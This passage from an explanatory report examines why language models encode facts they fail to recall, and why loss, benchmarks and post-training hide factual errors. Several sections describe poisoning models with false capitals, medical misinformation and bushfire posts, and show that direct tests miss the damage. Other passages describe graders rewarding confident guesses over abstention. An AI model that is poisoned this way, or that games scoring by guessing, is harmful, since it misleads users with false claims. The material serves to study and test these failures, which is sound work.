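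| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, however, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, they still failed to recall 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but encoded fewer of the facts, so not every leading model encodes nearly all of them. Even so, over 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 did not know were encoded but could not be recalled.

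In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall better. However, recall failures rose partly because the larger models had encoded more facts that they could then fail to recall. As a share of the facts each model encoded, direct recall improved from 6% in the smallest model to 47% in the largest, with the two middle sizes in between.

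Rarity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. Everyday wording made no detectable difference in any of 104 comparisons.

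### Facts a model can recite but not use

How a model learned a fact can determine whether it can recall that fact when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. The researchers trained small models on these biographies until the models could predict the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. On average, the models answered 9.7% of these questions correctly. Accuracy was 33% for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and averaged about 5% for the other details.

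The researchers then gave each person five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order. With the same model and training settings, accuracy rose to 96.6%. New wording alone raised it to 41%, and shuffling the same six sentences five times raised it to 70%. Six different versions of the newsletter's notice about Tarrow would probably help more than six identical copies, especially if the details came in a different order in each.

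To see what had changed inside the models, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a detail from the network's internal values at one point in the text. In a model trained on one biography per person, the probe could hardly predict the employer when placed just after the person's name, but was right almost every time when placed just before the employer's name. The network had learned something like "a person born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", and had not linked the employer to the person's name. A question supplies only that name, which isn't enough for the network to recall the employer. After training on five varied biographies per person, a probe at the name could predict nearly all six details.

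Later training on questions did not repair the single-biography models, even when a network of 682 million parameters had been trained on each text 1,350 times. Such a model would pass the completion task but fail the questions, so an auditor using knowledge profiles would record a recall failure. Calderon and colleagues suggest post-training as a remedy for such failures, but it did not work in these experiments. Changing pre-training did, either by varying the texts or by mixing in questions about some of the people. Mixing in questions raised accuracy on the remaining people to 86.6% with only one biography each.

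Other people's biographies can also help. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding a collection of books and Wikipedia articles did not have this effect, so the added text had to be of a similar kind. Web training data includes many varied biographies, so a model trained on it may be better able to recall the facts in Tarrow's single notice than the worst of these results suggest.

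### The reversal curse

Pre-training also favours the order in which a text presents a fact. When a network trains on "Agnes Tarrow was born on 9 October 1887", the loss rewards it for predicting the date from the name but not the name from the date, because the name comes first.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can recall a fact in the reverse of the order it was trained on. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as Uriah Hawthorne being the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Given a description, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time if the description had come before the name in training, and never if the name had come first. In that second case, the right name was no more probable than any other name in the set. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, because they all kept the same order.

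"The Reversal Curse" found a similar imbalance in real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who her son is. Yet the same model can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt.

The 9-point gap in GPT-5 is much smaller, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because WikiProfile's reverse questions also include helpful details. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) expect the problem to persist even in models trained on the entire internet, because most facts appear too rarely to turn up in both orders. They propose training on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. Models trained this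 way did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally with the same amount of computation.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that fails a reverse question has stored the answer. Calderon and colleagues argue that it has, because reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and were easier for 9 of the 13 models. But a multiple-choice question puts both names in the prompt. If the question is which band a bassist plays in, a model could recall the bassist of each listed band without having stored any link from the bassist to the band. The encoding tasks don't settle this either, because they only test for the object and include the subject in the passage.

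Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give a reason to doubt that models use one stored fact to answer questions in both directions. They trained models to fill in masked parts of a sentence, which can overcome the reversal curse. On facts about invented celebrities, reverse accuracy was 86.4% for a BERT model and 45.0% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It dropped to zero when training never masked the subject, so that the models never had to predict it. Inside the successful models, a fact and its reverse looked no more closely related than various other pairs of facts, so the researchers conclude that the models probably stored the two separately. They looked only for simple relationships in small models, so a more complex link could still exist. If they are right, some of the "recall failures" in WikiProfile are really missing reverse entries,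 and training on both directions would be the right remedy.

### Right answers that never come out

A model may also rank the right answer first by some internal measure and still never generate it. To look for such cases, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured knowledge of a fact as

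K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs

where each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and the ranking is correct if the right one gets the higher score. They compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with the score from a probe of its internal values. The probe ranked answers better in every test, with K on average 40% higher than for the best of the output scores. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3.

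One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly and put "Volvo Buses" at the top, while the output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. An auditor is therefore unlikely to find these facts just by repeating a question. Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

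These results support the idea that a model can store facts it cannot recall, but they don't prove it in every case. Recognising the best of several candidate answers is easier than producing it, and when there are few wrong candidates, a perfect ranking can happen by luck. The researchers also trained the probe on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, although they kept the tested facts out of them.

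Sok and colleagues tested production more directly by supplying the first token of the right answer. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers with at least two tokens. The share was between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest models, so it didn't shrink as models grew. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement depended on which token was supplied.

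For Tarrow, though, that token would be the "9" of "9 October 1887", which could help a model that had learned only her approximate birthday. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong beginnings that were equally probable under the model and led to the same type of answer. The models continued the right beginnings with more confidence, even when they would not have generated those beginnings on their own. Most of the errors that the hint corrected also disappeared in some attempts when the models reasoned before answering, without a hint.

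### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps models answer questions like "When was Agnes Tarrow born?", which is surprising because these questions require no reasoning. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2, and Gemini 3 Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from 21 points to 12.5.

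Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to think, thinking made right answers more consistent across the eight attempts. This suggests that thinking doesn't help just by making answers more varied, which would give the model more chances to hit on the right one but would make its answers to each question less consistent. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, consistency fell, so a prompt alone may not be enough.

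In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identified two ways in which thinking helps. One is by adding computation, because each additional token gives the network another round of calculation before it answers. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler ones. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit came at least partly from the length. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition lowered accuracy on SimpleQA Verified.

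The other way is to bring up related facts. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got it right with thinking, when it listed the kings in order. The researchers then turned thinking off and put the related facts from that list into the prompt, leaving out the answer, and the model still answered correctly. Given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. To recall Tarrow's birthday, a model might first generate what it has stored about Leeds, dye chemistry and her colleagues, making the context more like the passage where it learned the date.

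False related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Much of this difference arises because hard questions produce both kinds of error, and it shrank but did not disappear when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts that stated at least one fact and no false ones raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. The researchers checked the facts with a web search, so a developer using this method could search for the answer instead.

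Current models may not yet use thinking as well as they could to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions. Adding an instruction to think step by step improved their recall, although models don't need this instruction for mathematics or coding. The paper proposes reinforcement learning on factual questions with known answers. This training rewards any intermediate text that leads to the right answer, even if the text is illogical or makes no sense to a human reader.

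Thinking also takes time and computation. The leading models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts in WikiProfile only by thinking, and a model would have to identify the questions about those facts to avoid thinking about every question.

### How far to trust the gap

The definitions make recall look worse than storage, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model passes each of the six tasks 90% of the time, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴), despite doing equally well on every task. Results for the same fact tend to agree, so the true effect is smaller, but an auditor should still look at the separate scores. GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its encoded facts by the full definition, but would have failed on 17% if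 it only had to pass the two direct questions. About half of its shortfall comes from also requiring the reverse answers, which many users will never need.

The passage could also help a model guess. WikiProfile's passages average 116 words, and a list of a band's members narrows down the possible bassists. The selection rules exclude easy guesses, and the smallest Gemma model reproduced only 14.3% of the objects, so most of them are not obvious. But stronger models guess better, and the benchmark has no comparison group of facts that the models could not have learned. An auditor could build one from passages about events that happened after a model's training ended and measure how often the model completes them correctly. Guessing is a much smaller concern for an exact birthday, which has 365 possible values even if the passage includes the year.

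Other choices in the method seem to matter less. When the pass mark was raised from 0.5 to 0.99, the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts, and the recall failures remained. Graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of a sample of answers.

WikiProfile's reliance on Wikipedia is a more important limitation, because developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training and even its least-viewed pages are about subjects that somebody considered worth an article. The benchmark also excludes answers that appear in a page's opening sentences and requires at least 30 words before the answer, so it would leave out most birthdays, which usually follow the name in the first line. A model that encodes 98% of the facts in WikiProfile may never have stored the birthday of a chemist mentioned only in a parish newsletter. To find out, the auditor would have to run the completion task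 on the newsletter.

### Room in the weights

A model can store nearly all of these facts and still have limited memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), the capacity study from the same series as the biography experiments, estimates that 7 billion parameters can hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A leading model can therefore have room for Wikipedia but not for the rest of the web. The low scores on Li's most obscure questions suggest such a limit, but that test didn't separate encoding from recall, so some of those answers may also be in the weights.

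Capacity alone doesn't explain the smaller models' results. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest Gemma 3 model could hold 54 billion bits, nearly four times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model, but the Gemma model still failed to encode 23% of the facts. Other text may have used up its capacity, or the facts may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to store them.

Facts that a model stores but can't recall also take up capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li regard that capacity as wasted when a model can recite a text but can't answer questions about it. Training on varied biographies, or mixing questions into pre-training, could therefore make more facts usable without adding weights. Developers can also influence which facts a model stores. In the 2024 experiments, putting a site's address, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each training document significantly increased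 how much knowledge a model stored, because the model learned to favour sites rich in facts. Documents from unfamiliar sites might benefit little from this.

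## Why training loss, benchmarks and post-training leave the errors hidden

WikiProfile doesn't include Agnes Tarrow's birthday, and nobody can test every fact. Developers therefore rely mostly on summary figures: the loss during pre-training, benchmark scores, and the grades given to responses during post-training. A model can do well on all of these and still get Tarrow's birthday wrong.

### What an average loss conceals

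Developers follow the loss throughout pre-training, usually on held-out text as well, meaning text the network doesn't train on. Because the loss is an average over all tokens, even a drastic change on rare facts hardly moves it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 carries a rare fact, and that the loss on those tokens rises from 2 nats to 8. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) The probability of the right token has then dropped from about 13.5% to 0.03%, so the network has practically lost these facts. The average loss rises by only

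(8 − 2) / 10,000 = 0.0006

If the loss on all other tokens fell by 0.0006 in the same period, the average wouldn't change. A developer could measure the loss on rare facts separately, but only after someone has picked out the tokens that state them. The held-out text probably doesn't include a particular fact such as Tarrow's birthday.

The loss also doesn't measure what happens after a mistake, because the training program calculates each prediction from the correct text before it. If the text is "Agnes Tarrow was born on 9 October 1887" and the network favours "19" for the day, the program records a high loss on that token, but the network still predicts the month from the correct "9". When the model answers a user's question, the wrong day stays in the context, and the model generates the rest of the answer from it. Errors can then build on each other within one answer, and a low loss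 is no evidence about how the model continues from them.

### False shortcuts at a low loss

In an April 2026 experiment, factual errors became more common after the loss was already low. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats knowledge as a graph in which people are points and their relations are links. If David is linked to John and John to Kim, a model that goes directly from David to Kim has invented a link. The researchers call this path compression.

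In the first experiment, small transformers were trained on paths through artificial graphs of 1,000 points, grouped into communities with few links between them. A generated path counted as correct only if all its links existed in the graph. Accuracy was nearly perfect at first, then declined during training. It fell from 97% to 85% in a graph with 50 communities, but only from 100% to 98% in one with ten. The transformers tended to skip the poorly connected points that join two communities and jump to better connected ones.

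Dai and colleagues suggest that the networks confuse appearing in the same text with being directly linked. Kim often appears a few words after David, so a network gives her some probability of being the next person. If John rarely appears, her probability can exceed his.

To test this in ordinary language, the researchers invented 500 people with 40 kinds of relations and had a Gemini model turn paths between them into stories of about 80 words. In one story, Kimberly King works with Marlene Beck, whose friend Scott Cox has Gary Murphy as his supervisor. The researchers trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on these stories, then had them generate new ones from a starting name. The chains of people were most complete early in training, when the loss on both training and held-out text was already fairly low. They later became shorter and never recovered, and adding layers didn't prevent this.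 A developer who picked the version with the lowest loss would therefore have missed the one with the most complete chains.

The story experiment measured only chain length, and a story that leaves someone out isn't necessarily false. The artificial-graph experiments do show false links, but those networks trained on the same data many times, which encourages this kind of overfitting. Real pre-training repeats most web pages far less often, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

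Further training repaired some of the damage. In networks that started at 85%, 75% and 68% accuracy, reinforcement learning that rewarded true links raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it by up to about 20, but could make the most affected network worse. Both methods require a list of the true links, which a developer looking for unknown errors doesn't have.

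### What a benchmark is likely to miss

After pre-training, developers run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Consider a class of questions that makes up one in 10,000 of users' queries, and a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random from those queries. The chance that the benchmark contains no question from the class is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 0.905

or about 90%. It would take some 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including even one. If one did turn up in the 1,000, a wrong answer would lower the score by a tenth of a percentage point. An assistant that handles 100 million queries a day would meanwhile get 10,000 from this class every day.

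Benchmarks aren't random samples of what people ask, either. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, which describes how the research organisation runs the 1,000-question test, gives the mix as 18% politics, 16% science and technology, 15% art, 12% sports and smaller shares of other subjects. People wrote the questions, and developers kept those that older models such as GPT-4 often failed to answer correctly. Question writers also had to be able to verify the answers, which favours facts with good sources over those recorded only in obscure ones. Some models may also have trained on the questions, as Epoch AI suspects of Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Such a model's score would be a poor guide to its accuracy on other facts.

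Benchmarks can miss the effects of false training text even on the subject they test. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without small amounts of medical misinformation. Standard tests did not reveal the misinformation. Clinical reviewers also assessed the potential harm of passages the models generated, without knowing which model had produced them. This kind of review examines the statements a model makes in use, but it takes expert time and can cover only a small sample.

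A benchmark score can also fall for reasons unrelated to falsehood. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on false statements about a capital city, and its score on the 14,042 questions of MMLU fell by 4.4 percentage points. A copy trained in the same way on true statements fell by 4.1 points, a difference within the range of chance. In a second pair, trained on statements about the spleen, the scores fell by 8.0 and 7.8 points. The additional training caused almost all of the damage, but without the truthful copies a developer would have blamed the false statements.

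### A game about capital cities

A developer who suspects a particular falsehood can ask the model about it directly. Most studies of false training text, including Churina and colleagues', also measure success this way. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's direct answer about a fact predicts its decisions when they depend on that fact.

The researchers continued training eight models on short statements about capitals. The main set-up used 43 countries, and every model saw 465 true statements about each of 11 target countries. One copy of each model then saw 1,000 more true statements per target, while the other saw 1,000 false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Their training was otherwise the same. The researchers also trained some truthful copies with a different random seed to see how much two truthful models disagree by chance.

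The game uses a board of eight cities: the true capital, the false one and six others. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities. The model never sees the board. Each city has its own pattern of seven answers, the ones that would be correct if it were the capital, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. This rule is fixed, so the program's choice changes only if the model's answers do. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. The program can pick Berlin over Paris only if at least three of the four answers that separate them match Berlin's pattern, or if two do and the tie-break goes to Berlin.

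In the direct test, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the true and false capitals as completions of a sentence. The table shows results for five of the eight models.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct test | False capital chosen in game, after true training | False capital chosen in game, after false training | Game accuracy, after true training | Game accuracy, after false training |
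|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

All of these models preferred the false capital almost every time in the direct test, but their results in the game varied widely. The game tolerates single errors, which explains only part of the gap. On one question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained copies.

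Counting only how often a model chooses the false capital also understates the harm. Gemma 2 lost 26 points of accuracy, but it chose the false capital only 10 points more often. When some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the city whose pattern matches them most closely can be a third one, such as Rome. Someone who saw only the choice of Rome would think it unrelated to any falsehood about Berlin.

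### Facts that pass the direct test

With 500 false statements per fact instead of 1,000, the two smaller Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. An auditor would have marked these facts as correct. Yet these facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of the 18 in the larger model. Between two truthfully trained copies, such switches occurred on only about three boards for the smallest model and one or two for the larger.

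The probabilities changed a great deal even where the winning answer stayed the same. In the smallest model's passing cases, the true capital's average lead fell from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15, which means that, per token, it went from about 100 million times as likely as the false capital to 1.16 times as likely. An auditor should therefore record the size of the lead as well as which answer wins. The lead was still a poor guide to how much the decisions changed, since its rank correlation with the change ranged from −0.63 to 0.77 across training runs.

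A model's error about a country's capital can also stay hidden until the model writes an intermediate step. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with two-step questions, such as which currency people use in a country's capital or which continent that city is on. One version of the prompt called for the answer alone, and the other had the model write down the capital before answering. Across 231 questions to three 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on false capitals, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they answered directly. Gekhman and colleagues found that intermediate text can help a model recall a fact, but here it brought out errors that short answers had concealed.

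### Correcting the answer

Further training on unrelated text doesn't help repair a known falsehood. After further training on text that left out the target countries, one group of models began their answers with the false capital on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers.

In one experiment, though, the researchers replaced every true statement about the targets with a false one, then made this correction by training the models on the true statements. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but their game accuracy fell from between 81% and 94% to 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Truthful copies that went through the same correction scored 88.4% in the game.

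The models answered "true" to about half of the questions, whether or not that was correct. They had not returned to the false capital, which the program chose on only 25 of 825 boards. The correction had improved their answers to one kind of question about the fact and made their answers to another kind worse. This result comes from a single Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. When the models had trained on the false statements alongside the true ones, rather than in place of them, correction lowered game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%. In Llama and Gemma, even the copies that had no false training became worse at making decisions after correction, so false training can't explain the loss there. Developers should still test a corrected fact in several kinds of task, because a model that passes the original question may have learned only how to answer that question.

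These experiments also used very large amounts of false text. At 1,000 statements per fact, the false text made up about 35% of the training tokens, far more than a misprint about Tarrow could reach.

### The bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu's other case used real misinformation, in a much smaller amount. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action, including cautions, against 183 people and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

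The researchers trained a small Qwen model on text that included 100 passages from these posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. They trained other copies with corrected versions of the passages or with neutral text instead. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts and three training runs per condition. In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the posts claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three answers from the models trained on corrected versions and one from those trained on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. Requests for a briefing produced the claim in seven of nine answers.

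Only seven of the 15 answers gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so an auditor searching for 183 would have missed more than half of the false claims.

A further experiment separated the number from the wording. The researchers wrote passages that gave either 24 or 183 people and described them either as charged over alleged deliberate fires or as arrested for arson:

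| Training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving exactly 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each percentage is based on only 12 answers, but the pattern is clear. The models learned the false story from the wording, even when the correct number appeared next to it, so checking the training text for wrong figures would not have removed that story.

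The wrong number, 183, also affected decisions after the models had mostly stopped repeating it. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, then applied two fixed rules to the answers, one triggered by any number above 50 and the other by any above 100. The correct answer, 24, triggers neither. From early to late in training, answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86, often because the models now answered 133. Wrong decisions also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, and no final model in any condition gave the correct number. So the false posts made the answers worse, but some of the errors occurred because the model was too weak to learn the figure.

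### Why post-training can reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which are familiar enough for developers to target. But a person comparing two responses about Tarrow is unlikely to know her birthday and may well prefer a confident date to an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues argue that grading makes the problem worse by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p expects p points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it scores higher on average by guessing whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models both know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One abstains on the rest and scores 600. The other guesses, gets 5% of the remaining 400 right and scores 620, but the score doesn't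 distinguish its 380 false answers from abstentions.

If a wrong answer costs c points, the expected score for guessing is

p − (1 − p) × c

To make a guess worthwhile only above a confidence of t, Kalai and colleagues set c = t/(1 − t). The expected score is then exactly zero at p = t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% to a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) For a model that knows only that Tarrow's birthday is in October, p is 1/31, or about 3%. The table shows what it and some better-informed models can expect from guessing:

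| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | +0.03 | −0.94 | −2.87 | −8.68 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the model that abstains in the earlier example keeps its 600 points, while the one that guesses drops to 240.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with false details. Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding specialised hallucination tests would help much while the main benchmarks continue to reward guessing. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to those benchmarks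 and stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. An auditor could then raise the threshold and check whether the model abstains more often.

The paper identifies an incentive but includes no experiment that trains models under different grading rules to measure how strongly the incentive affects them. Models from the same period faced the same popular benchmarks but declined to answer at very different rates, so developers can evidently teach a model to abstain if they choose to. When Epoch AI asked the SimpleQA Verified questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%.

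### Training on facts the model lacks

Post-training can also introduce errors when its examples contain facts that the model did not learn in pre-training. Suppose a developer adds the question about Tarrow's birthday, with the correct date as the target answer. If the weights hold nothing about her, this example trains the model to state a precise date without stored knowledge of it, and the model may then do the same when asked about other people.

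Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, simple fine-tuning on new information can at first reduce false statements and later increase them. In that case, a test early in fine-tuning would show an improvement and miss the later increase.

Later experiments showed that even training on true statements can damage a model, as it did Llama 3 in Liu and colleagues' study. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Llama and a Gemma model on 128 true statements per fact. Both then answered every direct question about capitals correctly but failed most tasks that required using a fact to choose between options A and B. The models had probably learned the capitals already, so this damage is not a case of learning to guess about new facts. A model's score on the trained questions can therefore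 rise while it gets worse at using the same facts.

### Tests that count wrong answers

A test can separate ignorance from error if it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately, but the way it combines them still matters. Google, which created SimpleQA Verified, uses the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If C is the share of all questions that a model gets right and A is the share it attempts, this works out as

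score = 2C / (1 + A)

Another guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model that scores 60% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right, even though most guesses with a chance near 30% are wrong.

Epoch AI reports only the share of correct answers. Since August 2026, it has also told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors, which reduced the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1%. This makes it easier to compare how much the models know. But Epoch AI's version of the test no longer measures whether a model would decline to answer when a user asks, and Epoch AI has withdrawn its earlier scores.

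*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test with a penalty for wrong answers, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it applies a penalty of 1. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which has a narrower meaning than the name suggests:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

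This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all its answers. A model that knows little can therefore have a low rate by abstaining. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro, released soon afterwards, answered 53% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, so it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Accuracy rose strongly with model size, but the hallucination rate did not depend on size in the same way. This fits the idea that post-training determines what a model does when its knowledge runs out.

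*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, the best net scores are now 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

We can work out from these figures how often two of the leaders were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly (68 minus 46), which leaves 10% for partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and just under 5% wrong, and left more than a third unanswered or partly answered. Claude Fable 5.1 is 9 points ahead on accuracy alone, but 8 points behind with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. With a penalty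 of 3, the scores would be about 2 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The Gemini results suggest that developers can greatly reduce guessing within a year, although the questions changed, so the comparison is not exact. However, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50% in July 2026, up 14 points from Opus 4.8, because it answered more often when uncertain. Its net score still rose by 7 points, so it must have gained more right answers than wrong ones.

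Training on published questions doesn't seem to have inflated these scores, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. Scores vary considerably between subjects such as law, health and software engineering, so a model with a good overall score can still be weak in one of them. Even Gemini 4 Carbon gave roughly one wrong answer for every 13 right ones, and users can't tell from its score whether a particular answer is right.

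## Detecting an unsupported answer as it is generated

A developer can judge a single answer by measuring what happens in the model as it generates that answer. Some measurements need only the model's output, and others need its internal values. They work best when the answer is a guess.

### A guessed date, token by token

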